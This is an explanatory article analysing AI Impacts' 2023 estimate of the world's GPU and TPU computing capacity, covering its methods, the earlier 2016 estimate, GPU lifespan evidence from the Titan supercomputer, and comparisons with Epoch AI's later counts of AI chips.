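# AI Impacts' estimate of the computing capacity of all GPUs and TPUs

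## What the page estimates, and the 2016 estimate it replaced

The research group AI Impacts published *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* on 3 April 2023. It is a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the combined speed of all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which companies train most AI systems. The best guess is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or roughly four thousand billion billion arithmetic operations per second, with a lower bound of 1.41 × 10^21 and an upper bound of 7.77 × 10^21. GPUs account for more than 99% of the best guess. The group warned that "this calculation is rough, and the estimates could be wrong."

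Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014, and Grace is still its lead researcher. The group gathers evidence on questions such as when human-level AI will arrive and how much warning people will have, mostly in reference pages that its staff revise. The GPU and TPU page has no byline, but AI Impacts (2023) credited it to "Harlan" in a newsletter for the first quarter of that year. This is Harlan Stewart, whose account also made the last edit to the page. Stewart was a researcher at AI Impacts before moving in 2024 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, according to MIRI's page *Harlan Stewart*. AI Impacts is now based at MIRI too.

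### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP that a machine performs each second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the capacity of hardware in FLOP/s. Google's language model PaLM, which AI Impacts used as a plausibility check, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train over 64 days (5.5 million seconds). That is an average of about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.01% of the estimated world total. Comparing PaLM's total FLOP directly with the world's FLOP/s would wrongly suggest that PaLM needed 640 times as much computing as all the hardware in the world could supply.

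People make this mistake partly because they write "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for both the rate and the quantity. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* quotes somebody who compared the human brain's 10^16 "flops" with the 10^23 "flops" used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and inferred that the computing needed for human-level AI already existed. The brain figure is a number of operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is a total that a single brain, at that rate, would take about four months to reach.

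A GPU performs many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, and game consoles, laptops, workstations and AI data centers all use them. A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning, which it rents out through its cloud service. The term "AI chip" covers GPUs, TPUs and similar processors that companies build for AI work in data centers, but not the graphics hardware in an ordinary laptop.

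A chip can work with numbers in several formats, and it does more operations per second in the shorter ones. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and bf16 use 16, and some AI work needs only 8. Since 2017, the chipmaker NVIDIA has also built Tensor Cores into its data-center GPUs. These circuits multiply and add whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, and those operations make up most of a neural network's computation.

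For example, NVIDIA's datasheet (2021) lists the A100, a data-center GPU, at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16 on the Tensor Cores, sixteen times as much. NVIDIA's fuller list for developers puts FP16 on the ordinary units at 78 trillion FLOP/s, so the shorter format accounts for a factor of four and the Tensor Cores for another four.

| Number format | A100, ordinary units | A100, Tensor Cores |
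|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 156 (using TF32, a faster substitute) |
| FP16 | 78 | 312 |
| bf16 | 39 | 312 |
| 8-bit integers | – | 624 |

*Peak speed in trillions of operations per second. NVIDIA also advertises Tensor Core figures twice as high, which apply only to models in which many of the numbers are zero.*

Later chips have the same gap. The H100, the A100's successor, is made up of repeated units called streaming multiprocessors. Each performs 4,096 FP16 operations per clock cycle on the Tensor Cores and 256 FP32 operations on the ordinary circuits, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* covers a wider set of chips and estimates, from limited data, a roughly tenfold speedup from FP32 to FP16 on Tensor Cores.

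AI Impacts counted GPUs in FP32 and TPUs in bf16. It therefore listed Google's fourth-generation TPU at 275 trillion FLOP/s, about fourteen times the A100's FP32 rating, although the A100 is slightly faster in bf16. FP32 is a reasonable choice for a total made up mostly of graphics hardware, but it understates the capacity of the AI GPUs included in that total.

All of these ratings are theoretical peak performance, which is the number of operations per clock cycle multiplied by cycles per second at the highest clock speed. Real work reaches only part of this peak, called the chip's utilization. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training jobs on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35–50% that they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had been set up to report utilization, and one job that reported 54% was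 actually running at under 26% because its software overcounted the operations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note to its page saying that the analysis had not considered the difference between typical and maximum performance, and that the figures probably reflect the maximum. At 20–50% utilization, the best guess of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s would amount to between 0.8 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s of actual computation, assuming every chip in the world is in use around the clock.

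The estimate is of an installed stock, meaning all the hardware that exists and still works at a given date, including chips bought years before. This is larger than yearly sales. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes two ways to measure such a stock. Researchers can count devices and multiply by the performance of each, or they can add up spending and multiply by performance per dollar. Hilbert and López think the choice usually depends on the available data. They counted devices, while AI Impacts relied mainly on spending for both its 2016 and 2023 estimates.

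### The 2016 estimate

AI Impacts (2016) had already tried to count all the world's computing hardware, of every kind, on a page dated 16 February of that year. That page, *Global computing capacity*, put the total at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. (It also converted the result into a number of human brains.)

AI Impacts estimated that the world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015. The range is wide because the market figures were inconsistent. The data company Statista had expected $418 billion of spending in 2012, but its later forecast for 2015 was $1,075 billion, and AI Impacts could not explain the difference. The cheapest hardware it knew of cost about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). Dividing spending by this price gives 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for one year's purchases. AI Impacts assumed that hardware lasts three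 years, so it multiplied by three to get 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts then reasoned that the true total should be lower, because people probably bought less hardware in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015, and much of what they bought was not the cheapest available. But hardware may last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen a little since early 2015, which would raise the total. AI Impacts guessed that the net correction was downward, by less than a factor of four, and cut the low end of its estimate to 7.5 × 10^19.

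That low end conflicted with an older and much more detailed count. Hilbert and López had inventoried 60 categories of technology, using more than 1,100 sources, and found that the world's computers could perform 196 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, up from 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world had less hardware in 2015 than in 2007, so it raised its low end to the 2007 figure, rounded to 2 × 10^20.

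The floor may be too high, because Hilbert and López measured instructions per second and AI Impacts treated these as similar to FLOP/s. General-purpose computers such as PCs, servers, phones and game consoles supplied only 3% of the 2007 capacity. The rest came from specialized processors, mainly GPUs, so the floor depends heavily on how an instruction on a 2007 GPU compares with a FLOP. Hilbert and López also included only three kinds of specialized processor and so missed some hardware, which biases the floor downward.

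### Why AI Impacts rejected a much higher figure

Two years earlier, Naik (2014) had compiled research notes on the same question for MIRI. MIRI explained in *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* that it hoped to judge, for example, how quickly a government or company could expand its computing for a push toward human-level AI, and how much computing a worried government could restrict. Naik distinguished capacity from use, citing an estimate that personal computers use 6–9% of their installed capacity. Naik's "guesstimate" for the computing the world actually did was 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s. If every computer ran at full capacity, the figure would be 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s, though Naik added that the energy costs would be prohibitive.

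Grace (2016) pointed out in *Mysteries of global hardware* that growth rates explain much of the size of that number. In Hilbert and López's inventory, the capacity of specialized processors grew by 86% a year between 1986 and 2007. Seven more years at that rate would turn 2 × 10^20 into about 1.5 × 10^22, just inside Naik's range.

AI Impacts objected that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s and a life of three years, each gigaFLOP/s costs $1 a year to maintain. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would then cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of gross world product, and maintaining 10^24 would cost thirteen times gross world product. Grace also compared Naik's range with the world's wealth and found that, after allowing for two more years of growth, it implied that computing hardware made up between 40% and 4,000% of everything people owned. AI Impacts' own range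 implied yearly spending of 0.3–1.9% of gross world product.

The argument holds against the top of Naik's range under almost any assumptions, but against the bottom it depends on AI Impacts' hardware price being right. If hardware in 2015 cost a tenth of what AI Impacts assumed, 10^22 FLOP/s would take 1.3% of gross world product, which is unremarkable. The same spending would buy ten times as much hardware, so the top of AI Impacts' range would rise to 1.5 × 10^22, above the bottom of Naik's.

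AI Impacts had some reason to doubt the price at the time. It noticed that its total implied growth of at most 25% a year since 2007, after two decades of growth at 61% for general-purpose computers and 86% for specialized ones. It suggested that prices might have stopped falling so fast, or that people had cut their spending, but Grace did not resolve the question. Much of the slowdown comes from the prices used on the page. For 2007 AI Impacts used a cost equivalent to $5 per billion instructions per second, and for 2015 it used $3 per billion FLOP/s. A fall of 40% in eight years would be very slow for computing hardware. It seems more likely that the 2015 price was too high, or that instructions and FLOP are too different to compare in this way.

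In a notice at the top of the 2016 estimate's page, AI Impacts now warns that the figure is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It bases this warning on new information that it does not specify and has not yet incorporated. It refers readers to the GPU and TPU page as a related, more up-to-date analysis.

The 2016 total covers all computing hardware and the 2023 total covers only GPUs and TPUs, so dividing the new total by the old one does not give a growth rate for either category. The ratio is between 2.7 and 20, which would mean growth of about 14–50% a year between the end of 2015 and early 2023 if both totals covered the same hardware. It could understate growth in all hardware, because the 2023 total omits ordinary processors, or overstate it, if an inflated price in 2016 made the earlier total too small.

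## How the calculation works

AI Impacts estimated GPUs and TPUs separately and added the results. For GPUs it went year by year. It multiplied the money people spent on GPUs in a year by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought at the time, and then by the share of that year's GPUs that still work:

C = Σ S(y) × P(y) × W(2023 − y)

C is the total capacity in FLOP/s, S(y) is spending in year y, P(y) is price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, and W is the share of GPUs of a given age that still work. For example, $10 billion of spending at 20 billion FLOP/s per dollar buys 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If half of those GPUs have since failed, that year contributes 10^20 FLOP/s to the total.

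AI Impacts ran the calculation three times with different inputs:

| Input | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow linear growth | Constant from 2010 |
| Spending in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Fast linear growth since 2017 | Exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for best-value GPUs |
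| Lifespan | Mean 3 years, standard deviation 1.5 | Mean 6 years, standard deviation 1.5 | No failures since 2010 |
| Capacity of all GPUs (FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |

### Spending

The dollar figures are market-research firms' estimates of the size of the world GPU market for each year from 2017 to 2022. AI Impacts cites six reports from five publishers, but the details are behind paywalls, so it could not fully check what the reports cover or how the firms produced the numbers. If the firms define the market differently, a curve fitted to their figures will show a change of definition as growth.

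The main doubt is whether the estimate counts integrated GPUs, which are built into the processors of most laptops. AI Impacts looked at a free sample of one report, for 2022, and found that it counted revenue from integrated GPUs, including Apple's. Apple does not sell its GPUs separately, so AI Impacts inferred that the report covers GPUs inside finished devices. It warned that if the report covers only stand-alone GPUs, the page might greatly underestimate the world's capacity.

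Integrated graphics are also a problem because an integrated GPU has no price of its own, so somebody has to decide how much of a laptop's price to assign to it. AI Impacts then converts that amount into FLOP/s at a rate taken from GPUs with known prices, and there is no particular reason for that rate to match the integrated GPU's performance per dollar assigned to it.

### Price-performance

The conversion rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022). They merged two older datasets and dropped GPUs from before 2006, whose speed ratings they could not verify. This left 470 models from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, released between 2006 and 2021. They then estimated how long FLOP/s per dollar takes to double:

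| GPUs | Number of models | Doubling time (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| All with FP16 data, in FP16 | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

AI Impacts used the fastest trend in FLOP/s per dollar for its lower bound and the slowest for its upper bound. The slowest trend can give the higher total because the total depends on how many FLOP/s a dollar buys, not just on how fast that number grows. That trend is for the best-value GPUs, which by definition provide more FLOP/s per dollar than average.

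The machine-learning trend is less clearly low. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that older machine-learning GPUs offered middling value for money, while the latest were among the better buys. A trend that starts lower and rises faster will eventually exceed the average, and most of the world's capacity is in recent GPUs. So this input may not reduce the lower bound as much as AI Impacts intended.

The upper bound assumes that everybody buys the best-value GPU, which is too optimistic. Epoch AI finds that, since 2023, the average AI chip purchase has given less performance per dollar than the best chip on sale. Most of the money goes to NVIDIA, whose margins are relatively high.

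AI Impacts chose FP32 partly because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no statistically significant difference between the FP32 and FP16 trends. This is a weak reason, because two formats can improve at the same rate while one stays many times faster than the other, as on the A100. The FP16 trend is also uncertain, with a doubling time between 1.7 and 3.6 years.

AI Impacts' earlier *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that prices were falling at very different rates in different formats: tenfold in about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16, and 5 years for FP16 instructions that multiply and add in one step. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought the fastest trend rested on too little data (nine points). Their own FP32 trend implies a tenfold improvement in about eight years, twice as fast as AI Impacts had found.

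Still, it makes sense to use one format throughout. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticizes "Huang's law", a claim about rapid GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for mixing formats from FP16 down to FP4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

A smooth trend also leaves out swings in price. Cards were expensive during the pandemic and the cryptocurrency-mining boom, and the average price roughly halved during 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Average graphics card prices have halved since the start of 2022* (2022). Market-size figures for the expensive years include the inflated prices, so if the prices used for the trend do not, the calculation overestimates how much hardware buyers received.

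### Lifespan

AI Impacts called its lifespan estimates "highly speculative". The best guess comes from anecdotal claims on a website that GPUs last five years with heavy use and seven or more with moderate use. AI Impacts took six years as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. About 98% of GPUs then survive to age three, 50% to age six and 2% to age nine. With the lower bound's mean of three years, half are gone by age three. (About 2% also fail before anybody buys them, because the normal distribution extends below zero.)

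The effect on the total depends on how much hardware of each age people bought. The following illustration assumes that spending grew by 20% a year, and that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years:

| Age (years) | Capacity bought (newest year = 100) | Still working, mean life 6 years | Still working, mean life 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 63 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 40 | 100% | 75% |
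| 3 | 25 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 91% | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% | 9% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 2% |
| 7 | 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Surviving capacity, all ages | 269 if none fail | 252 | 202 |

*The 20% growth rate is an assumption for illustration and does not come from AI Impacts.*

The assumed lifespan of the chips has a limited effect on the total because most capacity is only a few years old. Reducing the mean lifespan from six years to three lowers the total by 20%, and assuming no failures raises it by 7%. If spending had been constant over time, the same changes would lower the total by 28% and raise it by 19%. AI Impacts' lower bound is 65% below its best guess and its upper bound is 95% above it, so most of the spread must come from spending and price-performance.

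For the same reason, AI Impacts' assumption about spending before 2017 has little effect on the total. Hardware bought in those years makes up less than 1% of the surviving capacity in the illustration with a six-year mean. Hardware bought in 2023 makes up 40%, so the assumption about that year has a large effect. AI Impacts does not say whether it counted a full year of purchases for 2023 or only the first quarter. If it counted a full year, about 30% of the total in this example would be hardware that nobody had bought yet.

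### Whether the Titan supercomputer is typical

AI Impacts takes the three-year mean from *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which it cites as showing that GPUs in data centers usually last around three years. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory operated Titan, which had 18,688 GPUs, from 2012 to 2019.

Titan's failures did cluster near that age. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), together with Ostrouchov, reanalyzed the records and found a peak at around 3.5 years. But that peak describes only the GPUs that failed, which were 4,220 (22%) of the 19,319 installed before 2016. Not all of the other 15,099 reached old age, since some left the records early, for example when staff replaced them as a precaution.

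The failures also had an unusual cause. In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues attribute most of the failures between late 2015 and early 2017 to a manufacturing defect. The circuit boards had the wrong kind of resistor, on which silver sulfide formed until it broke the circuit. This could happen to an idle GPU as long as the power was on, so the failures are weak evidence of how quickly heavy use wears out a GPU.

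Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one failure a week until mid-2015. Even if every failure had destroyed a GPU, fewer than 1% of the GPUs would have died in the first two and a half years. Failures then rose to a peak of 12 nodes a day (each node held one GPU), and by July 2017 staff had replaced 9,500 GPUs, choosing those most likely to fail according to NVIDIA's model.

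AI Impacts' lower bound assumes that GPUs fail faster than they did on Titan. With a mean life of three years, 37% of GPUs would fail within two and a half years, and only 16% would still work after four and a half. Titan still had about half of its original GPUs after roughly four and a half years, even if every replaced GPU is counted as failed. The best-guess curve would leave 84%, so Titan falls between the lower bound and the best guess.

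Cooling also made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) finds in the same data that GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed most often and those at the bottom least, because of how the machine was cooled. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the original study's survival chart as showing that over 95% of the GPUs at the bottom survived for three years.

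More recent evidence also favors longer lives, though none of it is a measured failure rate. Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure has said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at full utilization, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server using the A100, which dates from 2020. The analyst firm theCUBE Research finds that companies most commonly assumed a useful life of six years for servers in their 2025 accounts, but this is an estimate of how long hardware stays worth using, not of when it breaks.

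People also stop using GPUs that still work. Oak Ridge retired Titan when it had a newer machine, and many old graphics cards sit unused. AI Impacts' formula removes only GPUs that fail, so even with accurate lifespans it would overstate the hardware in use.

### A check on the GPU total

NVIDIA's RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020, launched at $699 with a peak speed of 29.8 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, or about 43 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At this rate, the best-guess capacity of 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s would cost $93 billion, the price of about 130 million cards.

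The world could easily have spent $93 billion over several years, since it is less than 0.1% of one year's gross world product. The total therefore passes the test that AI Impacts had used against Naik's much higher figures. The real cost must have been higher, because the RTX 3080 was unusually good value and data-center GPUs cost far more per FP32 operation. But this checks only the order of magnitude and could not detect an error of a factor of two.

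### TPUs

Google did not publish how many TPUs it owned, so AI Impacts started from one data center. Google had announced that its site in Oklahoma had 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s of TPU capacity in bf16. Only this site offered the fourth-generation chip (v4), which performs 275 trillion FLOP/s. Six other sites had the older v2 (45 trillion FLOP/s) and v3 (123 trillion FLOP/s) chips.

AI Impacts assumed that all seven sites had the same number of TPUs, and that sites with two types had equal numbers of each. It got 2.93 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but did not list which chips it assigned to which site. The following reconstruction reproduces the figure. Dividing Oklahoma's capacity by the speed of a v4 chip gives about 32,700 chips per site:

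| Sites | Chips | FLOP/s per site | FLOP/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v4 | 9.00 × 10^18 | 9.00 × 10^18 |
| 3 | v3 | 4.03 × 10^18 | 12.08 × 10^18 |
| 3 | Half v2, half v3 | 2.75 × 10^18 | 8.25 × 10^18 |
| 7 | | | 29.3 × 10^18 |

Other arrangements, such as one v4 site, one v2 site, four v3 sites and one mixed site, give the same total because they contain the same number of each chip overall.

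AI Impacts' lower bound counts only the Oklahoma cluster. Its upper bound assumes that all seven sites have Oklahoma's capacity, for a total of 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That assumption is doubtful. Google advertised the Oklahoma cluster as larger than any other publicly available cluster, so the older sites may well have had fewer chips.

All three figures cover only the sites where Google rents TPUs to customers. Google also uses TPUs for its own products and research, and those could be at other sites, so the upper bound is not really an upper bound on all TPUs. This has little effect on the combined total, since TPUs make up only 0.7% of it. If Google had ten times as many TPUs as AI Impacts estimated, the best guess would rise by less than 7%.

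### Adding the two parts

AI Impacts added GPU capacity in FP32 to TPU capacity in bf16 because it considered the formats "similar enough" for a rough calculation. It cited a Google article as evidence that they have the same dynamic range, meaning that the largest and smallest numbers they can store are about the same, although bf16 stores fewer digits. Dynamic range has no bearing on speed, which differs sixteenfold between the two formats on the A100.

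Rating TPUs on the same basis as the A100's FP32 figure would reduce the total by only 0.7%, but measuring AI GPUs in bf16 could change it much more. For example, if GPUs like the A100 supplied 5% of the FP32 capacity, counting them in bf16 would raise the total by 75%. AI Impacts did not estimate the share these GPUs supplied, so its figures are not enough to make this correction.

The GPU figures are almost certainly peak performance, as AI Impacts' December 2024 note suggests, because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used theoretical ratings. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which plots newer data from Epoch AI, carries the same caveat. Google's figure of 9 × 10^18 is also peak performance, because it equals the combined peak rating of eight of its standard clusters of 4,096 v4 chips.

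AI Impacts attached no probability to the lower and upper bounds, so they are not a confidence interval. Each bound combines inputs that are meant to err in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would be unlikely to all fall in that direction, and the range would be too wide. But all three versions rely on the same market reports, so an error in those reports would shift the whole range. AI Impacts thought that the firms' methods could substantially change the estimates in either direction.

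## How later counts of AI chips compare

In February 2025, the research organization Epoch AI published a table of NVIDIA's installed AI chips by quarter, and in January 2026 it opened a database of AI chip sales, which it still updates. Both leave out gaming cards and laptop graphics, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute AI Impacts' total for all GPUs, but they can be used to work out roughly how much of that total was AI hardware.

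### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 2026 database, covers NVIDIA from 2022, Google from the end of 2022, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. NVIDIA supplies over 60% of the capacity. For each NVIDIA model m and quarter q, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips sold as

N(m, q) = R(q) × s(m, q) / p(m, q)

R is NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing hardware, s is the share of that revenue from the model, and p is the model's average price. For example, about $2.7 billion of A100 revenue in the second quarter of 2022, at $12,000 a chip, gives roughly 226,000 chips.

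NVIDIA reports the revenue. Epoch AI infers the shares mostly from what NVIDIA tells investors, and the prices from press and analyst reports. It estimates that an A100 cost $10,000–15,000 in 2022 and 2023, and an H100 $27,000–35,000 in 2023.

Google pays the chip company Broadcom to have its TPUs made, so Epoch AI first estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, of which 65–70% came from custom processors. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimated manufacturing cost. By this method, a fourth-generation TPU (v4) costs $1,100–1,500 to make, and Google pays about $3,400 for it.

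In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. For example, the interval for A100 sales in the second quarter of 2022 is 173,000–294,000.

For the 2025 table, Epoch AI used a different method to divide NVIDIA's revenue among chip models. It used a list of known AI data centers, with the type and number of chips in each. These chips accounted for about 20% of NVIDIA's data-center sales. Epoch AI assumed that the other 80% had the same mix of chips and scaled up the numbers to match NVIDIA's revenue. It also assumed that chips begin operating three months after NVIDIA sells them.

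| | AI Impacts (2023) | Epoch AI's 2025 table | Epoch AI's 2026 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | All GPUs, and the TPUs that Google rents out | NVIDIA's data-center GPUs | AI chips from the largest designers |
| Spending | Market-research firms' estimates | NVIDIA's reported revenue | Company revenue, disclosures and analysts' estimates |
| Prices | One trend in FLOP/s per dollar | Launch price of each model, less 30% a year | Estimated selling price of each model |
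| Number format | FP32 for GPUs, bf16 for TPUs | FP16 | 8-bit |
| Retired chips | Mean life of 6 years (best guess) | Mean life of 5 years | Not deducted |

The lifespans in the first two columns are not independent, because Epoch AI took its standard deviation of 1.5 years from AI Impacts. Epoch AI's mean is roughly midway between an estimate of about three years, from the Titan supercomputer, and one of about nine years, from Meta's training of Llama 3.1. During that training, 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days. Some of those failures may not have destroyed the chip, so real lifespans could be longer. The choice of mean lifespan has little effect on the result. A mean of three years would lower Epoch AI's latest total from about 4 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and a mean of nine years would leave it at 4 × 10^21.

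### NVIDIA's AI chips in early 2023

For the first quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's AI chips had a combined peak performance of 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about a quarter of AI Impacts' best guess of 3.98 × 10^21. But Epoch AI's figure is in FP16, mostly on Tensor Cores, and AI Impacts counted GPUs in FP32. Dividing the capacity of each generation by the ratio between its main chip's speeds in the two formats puts them on the same basis:

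| Generation (main chip) | Capacity in FP16 (10^18 FLOP/s) | FP16 speed ÷ FP32 speed | Capacity in FP32 (10^18 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 840 | 16 | 52.5 |
| Volta (V100) | 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Hopper (H100) | 28 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Pascal (P100) | 2.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Total | 970 | | 68 |

NVIDIA's AI chips had about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP32, which is 1.7% of AI Impacts' best guess, 5% of its lower bound and 1% of its upper bound. So if AI Impacts' total is roughly right, almost all of it came from graphics hardware outside AI data centers.

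These figures also give a rough size for the error from mixing number formats. Counting NVIDIA's AI chips in FP16 would add about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s to AI Impacts' total, an increase of 23%. (Many recent gaming cards have Tensor Cores too, so counting everything in FP16 would raise the total by more.)

AI Impacts' total may also include capacity that never existed. AI Impacts multiplied all GPU spending by a single trend in FLOP/s per dollar, and most of the GPUs behind that trend were not data-center models. An A100 at $12,000 provides about 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar in FP32, while the RTX 3080 gaming card provided 43 billion. If the market reports included data-center GPUs, the calculation greatly overstated the FP32 capacity bought with that money.

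For example, NVIDIA earned $11.3 billion from AI computing in the year to January 2023. That would buy 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s in A100s. At the RTX 3080's FLOP/s per dollar, it would buy 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 12% of AI Impacts' best guess. AI Impacts probably used a lower figure for FLOP/s per dollar than the RTX 3080's, so the actual error would be smaller.

Epoch AI's 2025 table ends with a total of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the last quarter of 2024, almost the same as AI Impacts' figure for early 2023. The match is a coincidence because the two figures cover different hardware and use different number formats. Converting the 2024 total to FP32 as above would give about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

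### What Epoch AI has revised

The 2025 table probably overcounts A100s. Its Ampere capacity rises from 3.1 × 10^20 to 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in the year to the first quarter of 2023. Allowing for the three-month delay, that corresponds to sales of about 1.7 million A100s in 2022. In the 2026 database, Epoch AI estimates that year's sales at about 730,000, including the A800, a version for the Chinese market.

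Most of the difference comes from the price. In the 2025 method, the A100's price had fallen to about half its launch level by 2022. If NVIDIA sold 1.7 million A100s that year, it earned about $7,000 from each, well below the $10,000–15,000 that Epoch AI now assumes. Replacing only the 2022 sales with the newer figure lowers the early-2023 total from 9.7 × 10^20 to about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP16. Measured in FP32, the early-2023 total falls from 1.7% to 1.2% of AI Impacts' total.

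The two counts agree better on the H100, and by late 2024 they nearly match. For the first quarter of 2023, the 2025 table implies that about 28,000 were running. The 2026 database has 39,000 sold by the end of 2022 and another 64,000 in the next three months, including the Chinese version. For the last quarter of 2024, the 2025 table implies about three million chips of the H100's generation, and the 2026 database has about three million H100s and close variants sold by the end of September.

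### TPUs

AI Impacts estimated 2.93 × 10^19 FLOP/s for all TPUs, which was almost certainly too low. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 185,000 TPU v4 chips in the five months to March 2023. At 275 trillion FLOP/s each, these have a capacity of 5.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Using the low end of Epoch AI's interval for each period within those five months gives 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. These figures leave out every TPU that Google bought before November 2022 and about 55,000 newer v5e chips that Broadcom shipped in the same five months.

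The correction could be much larger. Epoch AI suggested in a note to its 2025 table that TPUs might provide as much computing power as all of NVIDIA's chips. If that was already true in early 2023, Google had about 33 times the capacity that AI Impacts estimated, and AI Impacts' combined total should have been nearly a quarter higher. But Epoch AI had little data on TPUs at the time, and its sales data do not go back far enough to settle the question.

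### Checks against company disclosures and known sites

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation outside China and three million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's revenue model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the H100's generation and 15% too low for Blackwell. The first comparison is not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its H100 price range partly in response to Huang's figures, and a higher price means fewer chips for the same revenue.

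Epoch AI was less accurate about Amazon, for which it had no revenue figures. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. The next month Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Since each Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, the error is equivalent to the capacity of about 0.7 million H100s, or 4% of the capacity in the database at the time.

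Another way to check these numbers is to count the chips in known data centers. This works well when a company concentrates its chips in a few places. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 70% of Amazon's total. NVIDIA's chips have many more owners, and the list of sites behind the 2025 table covered only about a fifth of sales. Such a count gives a minimum for the total, but it can't show how many chips are missing.

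None of these checks applies to the graphics hardware that makes up most of AI Impacts' total.

### Growth since 2023

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI converts a chip into H100e by dividing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's.

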